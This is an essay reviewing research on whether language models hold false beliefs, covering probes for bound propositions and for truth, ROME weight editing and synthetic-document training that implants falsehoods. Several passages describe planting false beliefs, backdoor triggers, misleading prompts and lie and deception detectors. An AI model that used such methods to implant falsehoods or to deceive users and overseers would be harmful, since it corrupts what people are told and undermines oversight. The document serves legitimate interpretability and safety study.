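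The scores in step 3 depend on a matrix $H$ for which $b_E(k)^\top H\,b_A(k')$ is large only when $k = k'$, that is, only when the tags match. To find $H$, Feng and colleagues took a passage about two people and moved both tags of each kind to their midpoint, which left the model guessing who lived where. They then added a vector $x$ to the first name's activations and $y$ to the first country's, and subtracted the same vectors from the second pair. If $F(x,y)$ is the average probability of the right answers after this change, then

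$$F(0,0) = 0.5, \qquad H \approx \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y)$$

$F$ rises above 0.5 when $x$ and $y$ match in the model's own code. Fitting $H$ to labelled pairs would have been simpler, but $H$ would then have captured only the kinds of variation in those pairs. This method instead tests which changes help the model answer correctly. Unlike an ordinary probe, it therefore also gives some evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads.

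Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple sentences such as "Carol lives in Italy", then tested them on short stories that another language model had written from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. They scored the output by dividing the number of correct statements by the number of different statements in the decoded and true sets combined. For example, if the true set had six statements and the probes decoded five of them plus one wrong one, the score would be 5/7, or about 0.71. The probes scored within 10% of prompting the model, which the researchers used as an upper benchmark.

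Feng and colleagues also tested the probes in three settings where a model's answers tend to depart from the passage: when the prompt includes instructions meant to mislead the model, when training has given it a *backdoor* (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour), and when gender bias affects its answers. In all three, the decoded statements matched the passage better than the model's answers did. Suppose a passage says that Laura is a physicist, but a biased model answers that she is a nurse. If a probe still decodes WorksAs(Laura, physicist), the model probably represented the passage correctly and went wrong later. They conclude that language models often "encode a faithful world model but decode it unfaithfully". So a wrong answer need not come from a false internal state, even when the model isn't lying.

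These probes detect less of each proposition than their output suggests. They don't test for the relation of living somewhere, but output "LivesIn" because Italy is a country and the researchers allowed only one relation between people and countries. If a passage said that Greg had always refused to live in Italy, the procedure could well produce LivesIn(Greg, Italy). It also assigns every country it finds to one of the people, even if the passage mentions it for some other reason. The network may represent these differences, but the probes can't show them.

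### Who deceived whom?

The binding score is symmetric, so it is the same for Italy and Greg as for Greg and Italy. This creates no ambiguity when one is a country and the other a person, because only the person can live in the country. But a symmetric score can't distinguish "Desdemona loves Cassio" from "Cassio loves Desdemona". To distinguish them, the network has to bind each person to a role, such as the one who loves or the one who is loved.

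Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bag of Concepts?* that a monitor that lists the concepts in an AI system's activations would produce the same list for "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model". They tested whether the Jacobian lens, which shows words that activations tend to make a model produce, has this limitation. They used 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying who did what to whom, who was mentioned first, and the grammatical construction.

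In three models, linear probes on the full activations at the end of the sentence identified who had acted with 97.5–98.9% accuracy. When Dawlah and colleagues kept only the part of the activations built from the sixteen most active word directions, accuracy fell to 57–59%. Probes on a random part of the same size were slightly more accurate. Most of the information about roles therefore seems to lie outside the part that the lens can translate into words.

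The probes were trained and tested on sentences about the same nouns, so their high accuracy doesn't establish that the networks have a general code for "the one who acts". When the probes were trained on two pairs of nouns and tested on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to about 28%, well below the 50% expected by chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the set-up of the test. At the noun itself, accuracy was 59–64%.

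The word directions may still play a part in binding. In one model, removing the ten most active directions at the noun reduced accuracy on questions about who had acted from 99% to 74%, while removing a random part of the same size did very little specific damage. Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by steering and failed, but a separate check suggested that their edits may have been too weak.

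Other researchers have found richer structure in the full activations. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) studied OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS as it turned sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" into the passive. The model's activations for a single token seemed to combine several word-role pairs, and some of the roles reflected the grammatical structure the task required. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier studies of pairs left out the relation itself, and reports that models encode structures of three or more interacting elements across a whole passage.

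But models may not keep a complete record of the facts in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used passages in which people move objects between boxes. Probes on Llama 3.1, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters, did not find the contents of all the boxes in the activations for the final token. The model might work out what is in a box only when asked about it, much as a person can work out that there are fewer than ten planets without having memorized that fact.

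These experiments give good evidence that networks can represent one arrangement of things rather than another, and so can be right or wrong about a passage. But most of the evidence comes from short passages with a few kinds of fact, and it doesn't show that networks have a general code for propositions, including those with "if", "not" or "every". It also concerns facts that a model has just read and has to hold in its activations, whereas the Rome model's mistake is in its weights, where a model might store facts quite differently.

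### Representing a statement without accepting it

When Feng and colleagues call a decoded statement faithful, they mean that it matches the passage, which may differ from what the model accepts. Suppose a user gives a model that reliably places the Eiffel Tower in Paris a passage saying that the tower is in Rome, then asks where it really is. The model answers "Paris". A good propositional probe would still decode LocatedIn(Eiffel Tower, Rome), because the passage says so. That result would be poor grounds for concluding that the model secretly believes the tower is in Rome and has answered unfaithfully. The passages about Greg and Carlos don't raise this problem, because the model has no other information about either person.

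A model that understands any of the following sentences probably has to bind Greg to Italy:

- Greg lives in Italy.
- Suppose that Greg lives in Italy.
- Carlos says that Greg lives in Italy.
- It is false that Greg lives in Italy.

Frege would say that the same thought occurs in "Greg lives in Italy", "Suppose Greg lives in Italy", "Carlos says that Greg lives in Italy" and "Greg does not live in Italy". He would add that only the first, if somebody asserts it, presents that thought as true. A probe that detects only a name, a country and the relation between them might output LivesIn(Greg, Italy) for all four. For the supposition and the report of what Carlos says, the output would have the right content but omit the attitude. For the denial, the error is worse, because anyone who took the output for a belief would attribute to the model the opposite of what it had read.

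Li, Nye and Andreas's probe handles denials a little better, because it can label a statement false. But its labels record what is true in the game, and a model can keep track of that without taking the game for reality, just as a reader can know who committed the murder in a novel without believing that a murder happened. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a passage when it answers in accordance with it, a definition that includes a model playing along with a story. They add that they don't mean belief in the human sense.

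Chalmers makes the same point about goals. A system that represents Australians as unsuccessful might believe that they are, want them to be, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and each of these attitudes would lead it to behave very differently.

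## Is there an internal mark of what a language model takes to be true?

A probe that outputs LocatedIn(Eiffel Tower, Rome) shows that a model has represented the tower as being in Rome, but not that it accepts this as true. We could tell the difference if the model's activations also marked what it accepts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes such a mark as an internal tag that classifies a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to determine its output.

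Many theories of belief don't require an internal mark of what is taken to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein look for one because we can learn less from a language model's behaviour than from a person's, while the model's internal states are much easier to examine. We can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering her a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. This test doesn't work on a language model, because it can't collect the dollar, but we can record all its activations.

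### Probes that learned from labels

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell looked for such a mark in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements labelled true or false, roughly half of them false, about subjects such as animals, cities, companies and inventions. They fed the statements to language models, including Meta's OPT-6.7b, and trained a small neural network, or probe, to predict the labels from the activations. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they tried five layers, from the middle of the model to the end, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes did fairly well, which suggested that they had learned something more general than facts about the training topics.

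In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got similar results. They then tested the probes on statements containing "not", such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and five of the six did worse than chance. Training new probes on 550 negated statements about companies, and on the unnegated version of every test statement, didn't help much. On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

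The probes had probably learned a property that accompanies truth in simple statements, such as a close association between the things mentioned. "Paris" and "France" are as closely associated in "Paris is not the capital of France" as in "Paris is the capital of France". If the probes had found the model's mark for truth, the model would take both sentences to be true. The failure shows only that these probes didn't find such a mark, which may still exist.

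### A probe without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". To remove the trace of the answer words themselves, it subtracts the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimize

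$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\,p_i^-\}^2\Big)$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe for giving 0.5 to everything. For example, if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04. If both are 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, story endings and factual questions. Across the five models that had not trained on most of the datasets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer. Probes trained on labels reached 83.7%.

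The researchers also began some prompts with questions followed by wrong answers, to encourage the models to answer wrongly too. Most of the models were little affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So a model's activations can apparently retain the right answer when its output is wrong.

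This approach looks promising for false belief because the loss doesn't reward a probe for agreeing with the world, but it doesn't reward agreement with the model's beliefs either. The loss would be just as low if the probe had truth and falsity the wrong way round, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe in whichever direction gave the higher accuracy, which made 50% the lowest possible score. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple facts and their negations in LLaMA 30b, the probes achieved a low loss but scored only 50–57%. At two of the three layers they studied, their more flexible probes had learned only to tell which statements contained "not". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages is meant to remove this kind of difference, but that the most prominent difference left may not be knowledge.

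The problem would remain even if the subtraction worked perfectly. Let $x$ be a statement and $C$ the claim that people commonly believe it. Then

$$\Pr(x \wedge C) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg C) = 1$$

A probe could therefore satisfy the consistency condition equally well by detecting "true", "true and commonly believed", or what is true in some other possible world, such as that of a novel. Consistency alone can't distinguish a model's beliefs from a story it is following.

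The probabilities aren't the model's degrees of belief, either, because changing them from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 always lowers the loss, no matter how unsure the model is.

### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to labels but chose simpler statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", that the models were very likely to understand. They also included negations and opposites. They studied three sizes of LLaMA-2, mostly at the full stop that ends each statement, because patching experiments had suggested that the models store information about the whole statement there. Their simplest probe uses the direction from the average activations for false statements to the average for true ones:

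$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements comparing the size of two numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. It's hard to see what the two kinds of statement have in common apart from being true or false.

Truth probes might separate true statements from false ones by how probable they are as text. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements, because negation often makes falsehoods more probable. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave France the highest probability of any country. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. A probe trained to recognize probable text did worse than chance on datasets with negative correlations like this one, so the truth probes must have used information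 other than probability.

Negation still caused trouble in the smaller models. *Truth is Universal* (2024), by Bürger and colleagues, offers an explanation in which truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace of the activations. Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $n$ be +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for a statement with it. Apart from a constant, the activations are roughly

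$$h \approx t\,u + t\,n\,v$$

The direction $u$ indicates truth whether or not the statement is negated, while the relation between $v$ and truth reverses under negation. The product $tn$ is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so $v$ behaves like a measure of the association between Paris and France.

Among statements without "not", the true and false ones differ along $u+v$, and a simple probe will learn that direction. When we apply it to a negated statement, whose activations are $t(u-v)$, we get the following (assuming that $u$ and $v$ are at right angles):

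$$(u+v)\cdot t(u-v) = t\,(|u|^2-|v|^2)$$

The probe will therefore work on negations if $u$ is longer than $v$, perform at chance if they are equally long, and label true negations false and false ones true if $v$ is longer. Marks and Tegmark observed all three patterns in a model with 13 billion parameters. The directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles in later layers, and finally aligned. Training on both kinds of statement makes the contributions of $v$ cancel and leaves $u$, which would explain why adding negations to the training data helped.

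Marks and Tegmark tested whether the models used the truth direction by adding it to the activations for false statements about Spanish words and subtracting it for true ones. They measured how far this moved the model's verdict, "TRUE" or "FALSE", towards the opposite one. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model became as confident in the wrong verdict as it normally is in the right one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average-difference direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones. A standard probe trained on the same data classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but its direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

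These are strong results, but the direction Marks and Tegmark derived from probable text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, even though it was often useless for telling true statements from false ones. They suggest that this may be because truth and probability are so closely correlated for the Spanish statements. They also acknowledge that their statements were too uncontroversial to distinguish being true from being commonly believed. Their test measured verdicts on statements, so it doesn't show whether the edited model would also have mistranslated a Spanish menu.

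### Typos, translations and characters

If a model has a stable belief, we might expect the internal mark of that belief to survive a spelling mistake. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements by adding typos, negating them, translating them into French or Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on the altered statements, rather than reusing old ones, to test whether the activations still separated true from false. They trained more than 2,000 probes across ten models and scored each by how often it would rank a random true statement above a random false one, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

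For one eight-billion-parameter model, the probes scored at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. Scores fell steadily as the statements became less like ordinary text. The drop occurred with every type of probe, and even when the researchers considered only exam questions that the model had answered correctly. Scores fell more for history than for marketing or sociology.

That seems to count against a stable mark, but the model's own verdicts on the same statements got worse faster than the probes did. Some of the decline may therefore be because the model could no longer distinguish true statements from false ones. By Chalmers's rule that stable answers suggest beliefs, such a model has fewer settled beliefs than its exam results suggest. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe, but it counts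 anything better than chance as success, which is a low standard for reading beliefs.

Chatbots can also play characters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on "anti-factual" personas, and warns that a probe trained on bare factual statements can work poorly in a chat. If a user asks a chatbot to play a flat-earther, an internal mark might record what the chatbot accepts, what the character accepts, or both in different places, so it isn't obvious what the right reading would be. A reader of *Still no lie detector for LLMs* commented that, for an AI that can wear "many masks", a feature may work like a belief only under a certain style of prompt.

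### The label problem

Labels create a more basic problem for anyone looking for false beliefs. A probe trained on labels of what is true is scored on how well it matches the world, whether or not it matches what the model takes to be true. Haller and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "true" they mean true of the world, not in agreement with hidden beliefs. That definition is sensible for studying knowledge, but in a false belief, what the model takes to be true differs from what is true of the world.

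Imagine that a model gives stable answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right, and that a probe on its activations matches the true labels on 950. Let $c$ be the number of questions that the model gets right and the probe gets wrong. The rest of the table follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | $900-c$ | $50+c$ |
| **Probe wrong** | $c$ | $50-c$ |

The probe and the model disagree on $50+2c$ questions, which is between 50 and 150 because $c$ is between 0 and 50. The 100 questions that the model gets wrong are our candidates for false beliefs, and the probe contradicts the model's answer on at least half of them. A probe that matched all 1,000 labels would contradict the model on all 100. A probe that matched all the model's answers would score only 900, so researchers who keep the highest-scoring probe will discard the one that is best at finding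 false beliefs.

The 950-point probe may have found knowledge that the model's answers to those 50 or more questions don't reflect. The results for UnifiedQA suggest that this can happen. But the model's wrong answers might also come from a bias towards "yes". In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, adjusting the models' answers to divide them evenly raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, slightly over half of the probes' lead over the unadjusted answers. The probe may also have learned some regularity from its labels that the model never uses.

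Another possibility is that the probe detects what is widely accepted. A person who believes that the earth is flat usually knows that most people think it's round. If we trained a brain scanner on uncontroversial statements, it might detect her knowledge of what most people think, and we might wrongly conclude that she believes the earth is round. The Rome model might similarly represent that people generally say the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

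We could distinguish these readings by using questions on which they give different answers. If the Rome model also shares the popular misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, two questions are enough:

| What the probe detects | Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Is the Wall visible from the Moon? |
|---|---|---|
| What is true | Paris | No |
| What is widely accepted | Paris | Yes |
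| What the model believes | Rome | Yes |

To avoid rewarding a probe for tracking the wrong thing, we can train it only on questions the model answers correctly. The true labels then match the model's answers, so training doesn't favor either one, but it also doesn't determine which the probe will follow when they differ. If the probe marks the model's errors as true, that is some evidence that it tracks what the model takes to be true. If it marks them as false, the other explanations already discussed, such as hidden knowledge and common opinion, remain possible.

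Researchers who study lying use labels that depend on the model's own answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the Liars' Bench dataset, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This is an improvement, but it covers only lies on matters the model is right about. If the Rome model were told to deceive and said that the tower was in Paris, the definition would not count this as a lie.

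*Did you lie?* (2026) asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads its activations at the yes-or-no answer. Across the models tested, this probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.82. Asking whether the answer was "truthful" instead gave 0.79. The two questions are not equivalent when a model is honest but mistaken.

### Could a false belief meet the standards for belief?

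Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. The accuracy standard allows for some false beliefs because it applies to a whole system of representations and not to each belief. What the probe decodes should be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Davidson similarly advises that when we interpret someone whose language we don't know, we begin by assuming she is right about obvious things, such as whether it's raining, before we turn to harder subjects, such as monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein regard true beliefs as a starting point and hope to extend the method to systematic errors once it works.

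A model trained entirely on falsehoods might fail the accuracy standard even if it believed exactly what its evidence supported. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but decided that reasonableness was too hard to test and wouldn't explain a model's success. These are good practical reasons, but they support using accuracy to choose which representations to study more than using it to say what belief is.

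Uniformity requires a model to encode belief in the same way across subjects. A false belief can meet this standard, and if it didn't, we couldn't recognize it as a belief. Russell argued that we can't discover whether a belief is true just by examining it, and the same should be true of a model's internal mark of belief. In the Rome model, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" should carry the same mark as "The Colosseum is in Rome". If the mark appeared on all true statements and no false ones, the model would never be wrong about anything.

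The code needn't be a single direction at a single layer. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a more complicated scheme would also work if we knew where to look for each belief. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that we should judge a division by how well it helps us explain, predict and change what the network does.

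Use requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model starts recommending the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. A false belief can meet this standard too, and correcting it should improve the advice, as in Harding's test for misrepresentation. The standard is hard to apply because we often don't know what a model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one could have the same belief and use it to give opposite answers.

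In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four standards, using linear probes on the models' main activations and on single *attention heads*, the components that move information from one token to another. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for attention heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard think they support attributing propositional attitudes to language models on some functionalist accounts. This is probably the best evidence so far for a belief-like mark, but we would also expect strong sensitivity to truth from a probe that tracked the facts even where the model was wrong about them.

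Coherence, the standard the models did worst on, requires that logically related beliefs fit together and that rewording a sentence doesn't change the belief. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "The dog is to the left of the cup". Most of these experiments attach truth or falsity to sentences, much as Quine did when he said that Tom believes-true a sentence. If the mark stays the same when we reword or translate a sentence, that is a reason to think the mark depends on what the sentence says rather than on its wording.

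The Rome model's belief could be perfectly coherent, provided the model also believes the tower is in Italy and not in France. A false belief about a sum is harder to make coherent. If degrees of belief are probabilities assigned to sets of possible worlds, 7 + 5 = 13 has probability zero, so a model that accepts the sum is incoherent. Herrmann and Levinstein require only approximate coherence, which leaves room for mistakes in arithmetic.

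But low coherence can mean either that a model has conflicting beliefs or that it has none. *Are language models rational?* calls the first case irrational and the second *arational*. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational because she violates a norm that applies to her, whereas no such norm applies to a toaster. The paper argues that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others. Fine-tuning, which played a similar role for Coelho Mollo and Millière, can make these norms apply by giving a model's states truth as a goal, so that a contradiction is a defect. The paper measures strength of belief by the model's next-token probabilities, so its norms don't depend on finding an internal mark.

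*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that increasing model size alone did not make models' beliefs more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, although models with this training also made more logical errors.

If norms of coherence apply to a model, a contradiction can reveal a false belief without any labels. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd. But if a model marks both "The number is even" and "The number is odd" as true, and these marks are beliefs, then one of its beliefs is false.

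## What do tested cases of false belief in language models show?

A model's unplanned mistakes are hard to study because nobody knows in advance which of them, if any, are beliefs. Several research groups have therefore tried to give a model a false belief they chose, so that they know which falsehood to look for and can compare the altered model with the original.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, came closest to building the Rome model. They began by asking where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. Their method, *causal tracing*, needs three runs:

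1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all its activations. It predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one recorded state $h$ and see how far the right answer recovers.

The effect of the restored state is

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noisy},\,h\text{ restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

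Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the *feedforward modules*, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Meng and colleagues proposed that these modules work like a lookup table, taking a pattern for "Space Needle" as the *key* and returning as the *value* a pattern that carries what the model has learned about the Space Needle.

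They tested this idea by rewriting entries in the table, using a method called ROME (short for Rank-One Model Editing). To move the Eiffel Tower, they would average the tower's key $k_*$ over several short texts. They would then search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" while barely affecting how it continues "The Eiffel Tower is a". Finally, they would change one matrix of weights, $W$, so that the old key retrieves the new value:

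$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary across Wikipedia text and helps protect the other entries. The vector $\Lambda$ makes the second equation hold.

On their project page, Meng and colleagues show the result of this edit in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. When prompted about travelling to the tower from Berlin, the edited model treated the tower as being in Rome. It also suggested places in Rome in response to a prompt about nearby sights, before it had mentioned the city. They take this as evidence that the model had not just learned to repeat a sentence. Editing the attention mechanism near the end of the prompt, however, did produce something like repetition, since the new answer did not carry over to other wordings.

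"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL and measures how often the edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one.

| Test | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the false answer to the edited prompt | 22.2% | 100% |
| Favours it when the prompt has different wording | 24.7% | 96.4% |
| Still favours the right answer for similar subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% |

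For the Eiffel Tower, the similar subjects might include the Louvre, which the model should still place in Paris. The scores are impressive, but comparing two answers is an easy test, because "Rome" can be more likely than "Paris" even when the model's most likely answer is something else.

### A tower in two cities

All the reworded prompts still contained the subject's name. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of prompts without it, mostly in GPT-2. When a prompt about Rome left out the words "Eiffel Tower", the edited model produced text about the Colosseum. When the prompt was about Paris, the model still placed the Eiffel Tower there. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

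Edits also did not always carry over to other ways of referring to the same thing. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model answered English when the prompt used her name, but French when the prompt identified her by one of her films. Another edit, to the model's answer about where cheese comes from, sometimes affected its answers about "cheddar" and "gouda" but had no effect on those about "fromage".

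We can explain much of this from the equation for the edit. For any other key $k$, the matrix's output changes by

$$\hat W k - W k = s(k)\,(v_* - W k_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

For the tower's own key, $s = 1$ and the edit has its full effect. A prompt about the sights of Rome probably doesn't produce a key similar to the tower's, so $s$ is close to zero and the edit has almost no effect. If the key for "cheddar" resembles the key for "cheese", an edit about cheese will also change the model's output about cheddar, whether or not it should.

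It is harder to say what a complete edit would have done. One reader of the post remarked that the task would be underspecified even for someone with ideal editing powers. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" leaves open whether Paris still has a famous tower and whether Gustave Eiffel worked in Italy. A person who came to believe it would have to settle these questions somehow.

A successful edit does not establish where the model stored the original fact, because the edit might work by overriding a fact stored elsewhere. Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best at about the places that causal tracing had picked out. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between the results of causal tracing and editing.

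### Forty thousand documents about cake

A less targeted method is to train a model on documents that treat a falsehood as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, adapted a version that Rowan Wang and others had published in April 2025. In one case they tried to make Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 believe that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

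The researchers first wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true. This settled some questions that a single sentence leaves open. Another language model then wrote 40,000 textbooks, news articles, academic papers and other documents set in that world, and the researchers trained Llama on them together with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this separately for 24 false claims. Some were about events too recent for the model to know of. Others were false but conceivable reports of earlier events, subtle technical errors, or blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

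They compared document training with two other methods, persuasive prompts and an editing method newer than ROME. To see how widely each model used the falsehood, they gave it tasks that did not mention the falsehood. The cake model had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot they run their ovens. Editing mostly failed to affect the answers as a real belief would, but prompting and document training both did so, except with some of the blatant falsehoods.

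False beliefs instilled by training on documents withstood challenges better than those instilled by prompting. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer according to what it really believed. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the falsehood, and had another language model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false claim. Models trained on documents usually maintained all but the least plausible claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a compromise, training models to accept whatever facts appear in a special section of the prompt. This worked better than plain prompting, but the resulting beliefs still did not survive sustained argument.

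Slocum and colleagues implanted falsehoods in another model, Qwen3-32B, and found that making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference. In one run, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but it still settled on 450°F. This is weaker evidence of conviction than it seems, because the model rarely changed an answer it had settled on early in its reasoning, whether that answer was true or false.

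Training on paraphrases of the original description was about as effective as training on varied documents at making a model repeat the falsehood, but much less effective at making it use the falsehood elsewhere. Replacing the documents' invented experts and institutions with real, respected ones had no noticeable effect, and neither did removing them. We generally expect a belief to depend somewhat on the quality of the evidence for it, though people can be careless about sources too.

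The internal evidence is mixed. Standard truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the correct ones as false, but they did the same for prompted models, which gave up those claims under pressure. These probes may therefore detect what a model is going along with in a conversation. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to pick out implanted falsehoods in a smaller model, after implanting true claims as well so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing recent training. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed all those about very recent events and three of the five about earlier ones. The model may still believe the falsehoods they detected, since the training documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe might pick up on that.

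The researchers left out answers that favoured neither the truth nor the falsehood, which makes the behavioural results look tidier than they are. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model had no settled view.

### Errors that nobody planted

Most of a model's errors come from ordinary training. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of the test cases. It also described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, both before and after Meng and colleagues used ROME to change the profession it gave for Pierre Curie. Some of these errors might be false beliefs. But a model with no information about a subject will still give one of two answers a higher probability, perhaps because it is the more common word.

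Popular misconceptions are more promising, because a great deal of text repeats them. Yet repetition in the training text need not produce a stable answer. Suppose a model has learned that 70% of writers say the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and it answers "yes" with that probability. The honesty benchmark MASK records no belief if a model's three neutral answers conflict. If the three answers are independent, the chance that they agree is

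$$0.7^3 + 0.3^3 = 0.37$$

So MASK would usually classify this model as having no belief about the Wall. A model that says "yes" 99% of the time would give consistent answers 97% of the time, and MASK would then classify it as honest but inaccurate. This consistency check is fairly coarse, since a model that answered at random would pass it a quarter of the time.

Stable answers can also come from playing a part. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that this makes it hard to label examples from MASK and similar tests. If a model prompted to act as a company's publicist denies a fault in the company's product, it may be trying to deceive someone or just writing what such a character would say. The prompt might also change what the model believes, in which case a statement that contradicts its earlier answers could be honest.

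They suggest varying the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly isn't fooled, the second explanation seems more likely. The table applies this approach to a model that has said something false.

| Change | False belief | Role-play | Lie | Guess |
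|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in different words | Same error | Same error while the role lasts | Same error while the motive lasts | Answers vary |
| Tell the model to drop any pretence | Same error | Error disappears | Error may remain | Answers vary |
| Remove any reason to mislead | Same error | Same error | Error disappears | Answers vary |
| Set a task that depends on the fact without mentioning it | Error affects the work | Error affects work done in the role | Truth may guide work that the audience can't see | No consistent effect |

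No single row is decisive. A determined liar will keep lying when told to stop, and a guess can be stable if the model always picks the more common word. Some errors don't fit any column. Smith and colleagues mention a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The model probably has no opinion about Alice, and changing the user's name would remove the error.

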